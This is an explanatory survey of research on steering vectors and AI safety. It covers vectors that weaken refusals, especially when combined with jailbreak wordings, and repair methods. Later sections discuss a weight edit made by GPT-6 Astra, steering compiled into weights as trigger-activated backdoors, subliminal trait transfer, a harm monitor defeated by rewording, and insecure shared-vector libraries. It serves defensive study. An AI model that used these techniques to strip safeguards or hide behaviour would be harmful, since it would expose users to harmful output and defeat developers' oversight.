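In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. Like Panickssery and colleagues, they made vectors from multiple-choice questions. The vectors were for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and they avoided behaviours explicitly connected to refusal.

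Each steered model received 100 harmful requests from a standard test set, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The team sent the requests as written and in two simple jailbreak wordings. Another model judged whether each reply was safe, harmful or incomprehensible, which gave

attack success rate = harmful replies / all comprehensible replies

Steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points for some behaviours and lowered it by up to 50 for others. In the paper's main example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had an attack success rate of 4% without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Combining this steering with a simple jailbreak raised the rate to 80%.

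That example is unusual. On plain requests, the rate usually changed by less than 15 points, while increases of more than 30 points were common with the jailbreak wordings. Li and Kasneci, two members of the team, later retested the same model in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They report an average increase of only 5.2 points on plain requests at strength 1.5, for three behaviours that included self-awareness. This is hard to reconcile with a jump from 4% to 42%, although the two studies used different judges.

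It was hard to predict from a behaviour's name whether its vector would raise or lower the attack success rate. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, which makes sense if they make a model more compliant. But the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect.

Some of the extra safety came from refusing too much. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. Scores on two general-knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5 points, so a developer who ran only such tests would probably have missed the problem.

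### Steering towards compliance and JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a developer might use to make a model more useful. They made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of an answer. They made another vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. They tested both vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

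The table shows the intended effect of each vector and the change in refusals of harmful requests, according to two different judges.

| Model and vector | Intended effect | Harmful requests refused, judge 1 | Harmful requests refused, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 9% → 6% | 85% → 79% | 90% → 83% |
| Llama 3, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 2% → 0% | 25% → 11% | 86% → 30% |
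| Gemma, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 18% → 1% | 85% → 53% | 90% → 68% |
| Llama 2, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | 85% → 75% | 90% → 86% |
| Llama 3, JSON | Valid JSON: 63% → 69% | 25% → 23% | 86% → 83% |
| Gemma, JSON | Valid JSON: 69% → 81% | 85% → 70% | 90% → 85% |

Both vectors worked as intended, and both reduced refusals of harmful requests on every model. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the judges disagreed widely about Llama 3 even without steering, and by the second judge's count the JSON vector reduced refusals by only 3 to 5 points.

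On a separate set of 400 harmful requests, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. The team also used an automated attacker that keeps rewording a request based on the model's replies. Against Llama 2, it succeeded on 77% of requests without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

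The way the vector was built and tuned makes the compliance result less surprising. A vector that separates answers from refusals is probably close to a refusal direction with its sign reversed, even if it was built only from harmless instructions. The team also chose the steering strength partly to keep refusals of harmful questions low, and a developer who did the same would be selecting for weaker refusal.

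The JSON vector is better evidence that harmless steering can weaken safeguards. The team built it from examples unrelated to refusal and chose its layer only by how well the model followed the format. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and reports that these weaken safeguards too.

### The first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens mostly at the start of the reply. The probability of a reply to a given request is a product of two parts:

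P(reply) = P(first few tokens) × P(the rest, given the first few tokens)

A model tends to continue a reply the way it started, so one that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably become a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" will probably become an answer. An earlier hypothesis is that safety training mainly affects the opening. If so, a vector can weaken refusal just by making openings like "Sure" more likely.

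Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 49 to 1. A vector that lowers the score of the refusing opening by 2, relative to the answering one, divides these odds by e², about 7.4, and the model then answers 13% of the time. A jailbreak wording that lowers the score by the same amount has the same effect. Using both divides the odds by e⁴, about 55, and the model answers 53% of the time. This could explain why steering often did much more damage when combined with a jailbreak.

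To look for such a shift, the team had Llama 3 and Gemma process 125 harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers, with and without steering. They compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using KL divergence. For both vectors, the difference was largest at the first few tokens and then fell quickly. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because later words are easier to predict once a model has been given the beginning of an answer. The steered and unsteered models might therefore agree on those words whatever caused the lost refusals.

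The follow-up by Li and Kasneci offers better evidence. They repaired steering vectors using only the first four tokens of the unsteered models' replies to harmful requests, and the full replies became much safer. A reply's opening therefore seems to matter a great deal, but it doesn't always determine whether the rest is safe. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) describe a steered Llama 3.1 model that began with a disclaimer and then gave harmful help.

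### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

Steering might also affect how the model represents the request. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using Llama 3's activations. Such a classifier calculates a harm score w·h, where w is its direction. With steering, the score becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If w·v is negative, adding v lowers every request's harmfulness score by the same amount, so requests just above the threshold fall below it. A model whose refusals depended on a score like this would then answer some harmful requests because it had encoded them as harmless.

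The team used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, to plot the activations at layer 30. They drew a line on the map between the harmful and harmless requests. Under compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, as did 58.2% under JSON steering.

These percentages are not reliable measurements, because t-SNE distorts distances and Xiong and colleagues describe the line as only illustrative. The percentages also fit the refusal results poorly. The two vectors moved almost the same share of requests across the line, but on this model the compliance vector cut refusals by 14 or 56 points, depending on the judge, and the JSON vector by only 2 or 3. If crossing the line caused the model to answer, the JSON vector should have cut refusals by nearly as much as the compliance vector.

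Layer 30 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so activations there may reflect the decision to answer more than a judgement about whether the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the two separately. A better test would calculate w·v from the full activations, then ask the steered model whether each request is harmful.

### Overlap with refusal, and random vectors

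Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which a vector weakens refusal if it points partly against the refusal direction. For each vector they calculated its cosine with that direction and the slope

(attack success rate at strength 1.5 − attack success rate at strength −1.5) / 3

With one of the jailbreak wordings, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in the slope in every model except the smallest, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it explained only 2%. The relationship was strong in that model with the other wording and with plain requests. In the largest Qwen model, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength.

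This explanation also covers the vectors that made models safer, since they point partly along the refusal direction. But when the team removed the refusal direction from the vectors before adding them, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. The overlap predicts these changes well but seems to directly cause only a small part of them.

One possible reason is that models have several refusal directions, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also found, and a vector that overlaps with one may overlap with others. Later layers may also recreate the part the team removed.

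The prediction may not hold more widely. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Li's audit. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal. Their prompts included borderline requests but no jailbreaks, which might explain part of the disagreement with Li's results. A developer still can't treat a low cosine as evidence that a vector is safe.

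Random vectors can also weaken refusal. Korznikov and colleagues added 1,000 random vectors to each of several models and sent 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. On average, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 3.8%. The vectors were large, between half and three quarters as long as a typical activation, but Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell by less than 1%.

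The team then tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder on the Llama model, and the average was again 4.6%. Steering with 817 of them made the model comply with at least one request it should have refused, and the most harmful feature did so on 35. Many of the most harmful features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity". The average cosine between the 30 most harmful features and the refusal direction was only 0.03, so simple overlap can't explain their effect.

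Ong and colleagues also tested random directions and found that they changed an AI judge's scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20–0.25 for the typical significant side effect of a real vector. The two results are compatible, because an average over many prompts can be close to zero even if a few replies fail completely.

Some loss of refusal therefore probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. Li and colleagues didn't test random vectors, so it is unclear how much of their effect this explains. It can't explain all of it, because a general disturbance wouldn't make a model safer or reverse its effect when the sign changes. But the follow-up found that steering Llama 3.1 8B often weakened safety in both directions, which looks more like general disturbance. The success rate of one type of attack rose by 29.9 points at strength 1.5 and by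 23.6 at −1.5.

### Repairing the vector

Since removing the refusal direction had helped so little, Li and Kasneci used gradient descent to find a better direction, u, to remove from each vector. The program adjusts u to minimise

L(safety) + λ₁(L(effect) − ε₁) + λ₂(L(false refusal) − ε₂)

The three losses measure how far the repaired vector reduces refusals of harmful requests, departs from the original steering effect, and increases refusals of harmless requests. The limits on the last two losses are ε₁ and ε₂. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ each rise when the corresponding loss exceeds its limit and fall when the loss is below it, so nobody has to set them by hand.

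The table gives average attack success rates at strength 1, over three behaviours and seven kinds of test, from plain requests to automated attacks.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
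| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

The last column shows the repaired vector's effect on behaviour relative to the original's. On two of the models, the repair made steering slightly stronger. The main loss was on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept only about 75% of the effect when the vector was added instead of subtracted. The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had left out of the training.

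They also measured false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The repaired vectors raised these by at most about 4 points over the original vectors. The limits were necessary. When the team removed the limit on false refusals for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 13 points over the unsteered model. With both limits removed, they rose by 50 points, and the intended behaviour reversed because the model refused so many questions.

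The method needs a separate training run for each vector, and Li and Kasneci picked the three behaviours because they are easy to steer. They also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions at once, but this did not improve the balance between safety and steering effect.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy by changing the examples used to create the compliance vector. They paired 50 harmless instructions with answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3, the attack success rate on direct requests was 5% with the new vector, 36% with the old one and 4% without steering. Against the automated attacker, it was 76% with the new vector, 93% with the old one and 73% without steering. The model refused 1% of harmless requests with the new vector, 0% with the old one and 2% without steering, so the new vector provided half of the old one's very small benefit. The team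 tested this on only one model.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several other methods, which add a vector towards refusal only when the activations suggest a harmful request and are meant to leave harmless requests unaffected. A developer could use one alongside a vector for style or format. The protection would then depend on detecting harm from the activations. The Latent Guard monitor also works this way, and rewording easily defeated it.

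### Refusal checks before deployment

Testing a steered model only on plain harmful requests can miss a vulnerability to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods to make models with up to 8 billion parameters refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models stayed fluent, kept their general abilities and largely continued to refuse plain harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This happened even when the researchers designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

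A developer should therefore test the model with and without steering on plain harmful requests, the same requests with jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The harmless requests show whether an apparent gain in safety comes from refusing too much. Random vectors of the same length are also a useful control. If they weaken refusal as much as the steering vector does, lowering the strength might be enough to fix the problem. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes.

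The test set also has to be large and varied. If a vector makes a model answer 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 randomly chosen requests will find no failures 37% of the time. With 300 requests, this falls to 5%. Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that got past refusals in one category of harm often didn't in another, so passing tests in a few categories is weak evidence about the rest. The worst case can also be much worse than the average. In Li and Kasneci's tests, the original vectors gave Llama 3.1 8B an average attack success rate of 12.5%, but the worst combination of vector and attack reached 51.2%.

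Forecasts could help developers decide what to test first. Ong and colleagues used activations from the unsteered model to predict whether steering would strengthen or weaken other behaviours. For the major side effects their method flagged, it predicted the direction correctly 68–78% of the time, which is too unreliable to replace the tests.

Developers of new steering methods have begun to run such checks themselves. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that its method weakened refusals in some contexts and advises caution before deployment.

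Testing in advance is harder when customers choose the vectors. Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers from a Llama model through a public steering service, using the "brand identity" feature at the service's default settings. A company can't test every feature against every request, so such a service also needs safeguards outside the steered model, such as a separate filter on the model's replies.

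## Steering written into the weights: the repair of a small Qwen model

A steering vector normally works only while code is adding it to the model's activations. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which describes a case where the change was saved in the model's weights. They had asked GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, to make the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks. Within weeks, several critics pointed out that the edit was a form of activation steering.

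### Stopping the loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B can reason at length before it answers, but its documentation warns that it tends to repeat the same few lines. On 93% of the MATH-500 problems, it was still writing when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt given to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it. Astra could use Python to inspect and change Qwen's weights, and run Qwen up to 50 times on batches of practice problems or on its own texts.

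Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each made up of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran Qwen on all eight texts, averaged the activations at one layer for each kind of text, and subtracted one average from the other. This is the usual difference-of-means method, with very few examples. Astra scaled the result to length 1 to get r, the direction along which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

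Astra then edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. The fixed vector wⱼ that neuron j adds to the residual stream is a column of a weight matrix W, and Astra replaced each column it edited with

wⱼ − k(r·wⱼ)r

With k = 1, the column no longer has a component along r. With k = 6, a column that used to add 1 unit along r adds −5, so the neuron now pushes the model away from looping.

The MIT team released complete logs of Astra's work. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the search from these logs. Astra tested each version on a fresh batch of practice problems.

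| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, k = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, k = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, k = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of r | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, k = 6 | 55% |

The random direction barely helped, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the weights in general. For the final version, Astra chose the 64 columns in each of the two layers that added the most along r on looping text. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

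| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Instruction following improved because loops ruin any kind of answer. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, the MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The MIT team accepts that the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability.

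The result is solid. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs and ran the evaluation again. It is less clear how reliably Astra can do this, because the team made only one attempt for each budget of model runs. With a budget of 25 runs, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the instruction-following score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% with a budget of 10.

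Maier also objects that the team didn't compare the edit with simpler ways to stop the loops. Switching off the model's long reasoning mode, which is off by default, seems to work just as well. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with the mode off, at the same token limit. The sixfold gain was measured against the model with the mode on, a setting in which it was known to fail.

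### Why a weight change can equal a steering vector

Suppose part of a model multiplies its input a by a matrix W and adds a bias b, so its output is Wa + b. A forward hook that adds the scaled steering vector αv at every token gives (Wa + b) + αv. Adding αv to the bias instead gives Wa + (b + αv), which is the same vector. Apart from rounding, the two models behave identically on every input.

Changing W gives a vector whose strength depends on the input. Let s be a vector with one number for each number in a, and let vsᵀ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢsⱼ. Adding αvsᵀ to W gives

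(W + αvsᵀ)a + b = Wa + b + α(s·a)v

The activations still move only along v, but the coefficient is now α(s·a). This is called a rank-1 change because every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

For example, v could be (−1, 1), the vector that made "good" more likely than "bad" in the two-number model. With s = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, the added matrix then has the rows (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0).

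| Input a | s·a | Vector added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (2, 3) | 2 | (−1, 1) |
| (4, 3) | 4 | (−2, 2) |
| (−2, 3) | −2 | (1, −1) |

The second number in the input makes no difference, because the second entry of s is zero. In the last row, s·a is negative, which reverses the direction, so the steering pushes towards "bad".

Astra's edit has this form, where r is the steering direction and sⱼ is −k(r·wⱼ) for each edited column and zero for the others. At each token, the edit adds a multiple of r that depends on how active the 64 chosen neurons are. If k = 1 and every column is edited, the added vector is −r(r·Wa), which is the formula for removing a direction, applied to this one MLP's output. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) compares Astra's procedure to Heretic's, a program that removes refusals from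 open-weight models.

Astra's edit is unusual because it needs only one direction, and the equivalence is less useful for ordinary fine-tuning. Any change to a matrix like W is a sum of rank-1 changes, so we could describe fine-tuning it as steering along many directions at once, each with its own condition. But fine-tuning can change every matrix in the model, and a list of thousands of conditional vectors explains very little.

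### The same repair by linear programming

Finding r took Astra 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and the strength took about 8 hours of trial and error. Barry realised that the second task is a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently.

He labelled tokens in Qwen's own output as looping or productive, recorded the neurons' activations a at each one, and looked for the s that

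minimises |s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|

subject to s·a ≤ −δ at looping tokens and |s·a| ≤ ε at productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping, and ε is the largest acceptable push in either direction when the model is reasoning normally. No s met every constraint, so the program allowed violations with a penalty.

Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most of the numbers in s to zero, which leaves most columns unchanged. Suppose there are two neurons, with activations of 2 and 1 at a looping token, and δ is 1. Using only the more active neuron requires s = (−0.5, 0), which gives a sum of 0.5, while using only the other requires s = (0, −1), which gives a sum of 1. Every mixture of the two gives a sum above 0.5, so the program changes only the more active neuron's column.

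Each solution took about a minute. Barry kept only eight columns per layer and tested the results on problems he had not used for fitting or tuning.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
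| Linear program, direction from Qwen's output | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The last version used no language model other than Qwen. A simple program that detects repetition labelled the tokens, and Barry took the difference of means. He also reports that a plain steering vector has the same effect. If so, this repair doesn't need to depend on the input.

Wang and colleagues, at UC San Diego, did improve the repair further by keeping Astra's direction and training s, which they call a "sensing vector". They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. In Barry's results, the two directions differed by only about 4 points on each mathematics test, perhaps because he fitted a new s for each.

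### Whether this is native weight editing

The MIT team predicts that language models which reason about weights will soon optimise them natively, replacing today's training algorithms. The evidence combines quite different experiments. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what Astra was allowed to do in each one. The only networks Astra worked on from the raw numbers, without tools, had 17,000 to 172,000 weights. From these numbers it could tell, for example, which game a small network had been trained to play. To repair Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model repeatedly.

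Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have repaired Qwen in the same way. Wang and colleagues similarly describe Astra as acting like a clever researcher who combined known steering techniques with synthetic data. The repair also had a direct precedent in *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, February 2026), which turns steering vectors into rank-1 weight edits without any training. The method is meant to avoid the side effects of adding one fixed vector everywhere, since many behaviours depend on only a few parts of a model. For each part, *Steer2Edit* calculates the direction to write, the inputs that should activate it, and the strength, with a limit on the total size of the edits.

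The critics are right about how the repair works. "Weight editing" and "steering" are both accurate terms, since the first describes where Astra stored the change and the second describes what the change does. But "natively" is misleading because it implies that Astra found the problem by reading Qwen's weights, when the crucial direction came from Qwen's activations on eight short texts. Astra's work is still impressive, because it chose a suitable method, tested it against a random direction and found a working edit in about ten hours. Honnibal thinks models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all the team's tasks.

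### Steering only when a condition is met

Making the strength depend on the input can be useful for safety. Adding a refusal direction to every request makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so a developer would prefer to add it only to harmful ones. Researchers at IBM introduced a method for this, conditional activation steering (CAST), in 2024. In its simplest form, a conditional method uses a direction c to detect the relevant inputs and a threshold t:

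if c·h > t, replace h with h + αv; otherwise leave h unchanged

The documentation of Vauban, a software package for steering, describes how this works as a defence. The program checks how far the activation extends along the chosen direction and makes no change on harmless prompts. The documentation also describes a variant called AdaSteer, which uses one direction for detection and another for steering.

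A rank-1 edit also separates detection from steering, using s to detect and v to steer. But it has no threshold, so it adds some of v whenever s·a is not zero. Barry's limit ε on productive tokens is meant to keep these unwanted additions small.

Rewording a harmful request can defeat the detector, as it did with the Latent Guard monitor. Someone could also choose a condition for a harmful purpose. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built the backdoors in their test models in much this way, from a detecting direction and a writing direction.

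### What an inspector can find in the file

The repaired Qwen model needs no hook. Anyone who downloads it gets the repair, whatever software they use to run it, and can't turn it off by removing a function. The file has the same size and structure as the original. Someone who receives a model with a harmful edit of this kind might check the code carefully, find no steering, and wrongly conclude that the model isn't steered.

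An inspector who has the original weights can detect an edit by comparing the two files, though this won't reveal a hook. For the Qwen repair, subtracting one file from the other shows that only two matrices differ, and that in each of them the changed columns are all multiples of one vector, apart from rounding. The inspector can recover both that vector and s. Tools for interpreting unknown directions can then suggest what the vector does, and texts that activate the neurons in s show when it takes effect.

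The inspector cannot tell from the weights which way the direction points, because rsᵀ and (−r)(−s)ᵀ are the same matrix. To find out, the inspector has to run the model on some text and check whether s·a is positive or negative.

Comparing a model's weights with the original is much harder if someone has also fine-tuned or compressed the model, because nearly every weight may then differ and a small steering edit would be mixed in with the other changes. If the original is unavailable, the edit may leave no obvious sign, and the inspector has to rely on testing the model's behaviour and activations.

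Another approach is to look for known directions among the weight changes. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* makes such a direction by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding this direction to a model's weights, or subtracting it, can reduce sycophancy or make the model misaligned, and it often generalises further than activation steering before it damages general abilities. The paper also suggests monitoring weight changes during training for signs of worrying traits. This would work only for traits the developer had thought to make a direction for.

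### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Training can write a steering vector into a model's weights even when nobody intends it. Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on those numbers, it also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. They called this subliminal learning. It works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model.

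Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a single vector. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's output. They used prompts such as "You love cats." with Qwen 2.5 7B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, removed any data that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned each student on 10,000 examples. They then compared two vectors:

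teacher's vector = average activation with the trait prompt − average activation with a neutral prompt

student's vector = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before it, both with a neutral prompt

The cosine between the two rose steadily during training. When the numbers came from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

Similar vectors could be a by-product of learning the trait, so the team intervened on both the student's and the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the trait much more often. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher generated the numbers almost completely prevented the student from learning the trait. Steering the teacher with the vector, without any trait prompt,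 produced numbers that passed the trait on.

A steering vector has effects that people can recognise, such as more mentions of cats, and effects specific to one model, such as making some digits slightly more likely. Filtering the data removes only the recognisable ones. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, it can reproduce the remaining pattern in the digits well by adding the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. A different model would need a different vector to produce those digits. Consistent with this, vectors from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model made Qwen's number sequences harder for OLMo-3 to predict.

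This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones that steering could make Qwen prefer. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and the students didn't learn to prefer them either. Peacocks were an exception at first, because steering worked but the student needed ten passes through the data, instead of two, to learn the preference. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, even though those vectors didn't correspond to any recognisable trait.

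For small vectors, some mathematics shows why the data pulls the student towards the teacher's vector. If the teacher adds v and the student has so far learned to add x, the average KL divergence between their predictions is approximately

½(v − x)ᵀF(v − x)

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the predictions respond to a push in each direction. Starting from x = 0, gradient descent first moves x along Fv. The dot product of Fv with v is never negative, and it is positive whenever v affects the predictions to this order.

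But Fv can point in a rather different direction from v. Suppose v = (1, 1) and the predictions are nine times as sensitive to the first number as to the second. The first step is then along (9, 1), whose cosine with v is 0.78. Dividing each number by its sensitivity recovers v exactly, but magnifies errors wherever the sensitivity is low. With a sensitivity of 0.01, an error in the gradient becomes 100 times as large. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes the process as a noisy inverse problem and reports that correcting for F substantially improved the direction recovered from a single training step.

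The signal is weak enough that the training method matters. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they used LoRA, which restricts each matrix to a few rank-1 changes, but not when they trained all the weights. It also required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. Other researchers have reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. They also acknowledge that a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and that the effect was much weaker in Gemma.

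A developer who trains a model on another model's output can't rule out an unwanted trait just by reading the data. Measuring the student's vector is a useful extra check because the developer doesn't need to know which trait to look for. It requires only the model before and after fine-tuning and some neutral prompts. The developer still has to work out what the vector means, and the check would miss a trait that doesn't shift the average activation on those prompts.

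## Shared steering vectors and hidden behaviour

Someone who downloads a steering vector normally relies on a short description, such as "optimism". If the vector makes the model's text more cheerful and, as far as its author knows, does nothing else, this is declared steering. If the author adds another effect without disclosing it, that effect is hidden behaviour. Often it appears only under a certain condition, such as when a user asks about a particular subject.

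The JSON vector weakened refusals, which its description didn't mention, but nobody had intended this. A deliberately hidden effect can be harder to find than an accidental one, because the vector's author can check in advance that the effect doesn't show up in the tests a user is likely to run.

### How people share vectors

The popular program llama.cpp, which runs open-weight models on ordinary computers, has a built-in option for adding steering vectors, which it calls "control vectors". According to the manual page published by Debian, users can load several vector files at once. Many such files are on Hugging Face. One collection, gghfez's *gemma-3-control-vectors*, is for Google's Gemma 3 models and includes vectors for optimism and nihilism. The steering is disclosed, and a user can see immediately that it works. In the page's example of nihilism turned up too high, someone asks for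 an uplifting story about a girl walking home from work, and the model writes about a shift at a diner and "another parade of lukewarm coffee orders and vacant stares".

Python libraries offer more control. According to its documentation, the Steering Vectors library uses PyTorch hooks, so it can steer any model from Hugging Face without model-specific code. *vLLM-Lens*, from a UK government team, works with vLLM, software for running models on servers. Each request to the server can have its own vector, even when the server processes several together.

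*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) also lists ready-made vectors for Llama 3, Mistral Large, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5, and a paid steering service from Goodfire. People share far fewer vectors than models, according to the paper. Some share the example texts instead, and others use these to calculate the vector.

A user may therefore have to trust the person who chose the texts, the person who calculated the vector and recommended a strength, the developers of the library, and the site that hosts the files. A vector is also harder to check than a stranger's prompt, because a user can read the prompt before using it but can't tell what a vector does by looking at a list of 4,096 numbers.

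Three studies from 2026 show how this trust can be misplaced. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that a vector made from shared example texts for a harmless property, such as answering in Spanish, can also weaken refusal. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) shows that a steering plugin, a package that applies vectors to a model, can promote a brand while also making the model refuse harmful requests, as declared. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues) shows that a model's weights can store a steering effect that weakens the model's safeguards only when a trigger is present.

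### The audit of eight libraries

In the same paper, Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source steering libraries and platforms. None checked signatures or hashes, limited the size of an addition, or monitored activations while the model ran. All eight let hooks read and change the residual stream at any layer.

| Library or platform | Format of the shared file | Can run code on loading | Can access other files |
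|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch file | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |
| llama.cpp control vectors | GGUF | No | No |

The count of four that can run code is less certain than the rest. Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to pickle, a file format explained below, but they list no pickle format for EasySteer. They also say rotalabs-steer does not have the problem, although it uses PyTorch files, which normally contain pickle data.

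The finding about signatures applies to the steering files, but the software may be better protected. The vLLM-Lens package on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, comes with hashes and a signed statement identifying the code repository it came from. Users can therefore verify the program but not the vectors other people supply for it.

The libraries give every user access to all of a model's layers, which is more than some users need. A researcher studying an unfamiliar model needs that access, but someone who only wants more cheerful stories just needs to add one vector at a known layer.

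### What a signature proves

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a good hash function, changing a single number in a vector gives a completely different hash, so a user can detect changes by comparing the downloaded file's hash with the published one. This doesn't help if an intruder replaces both the file and the published hash. A digital signature protects against this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

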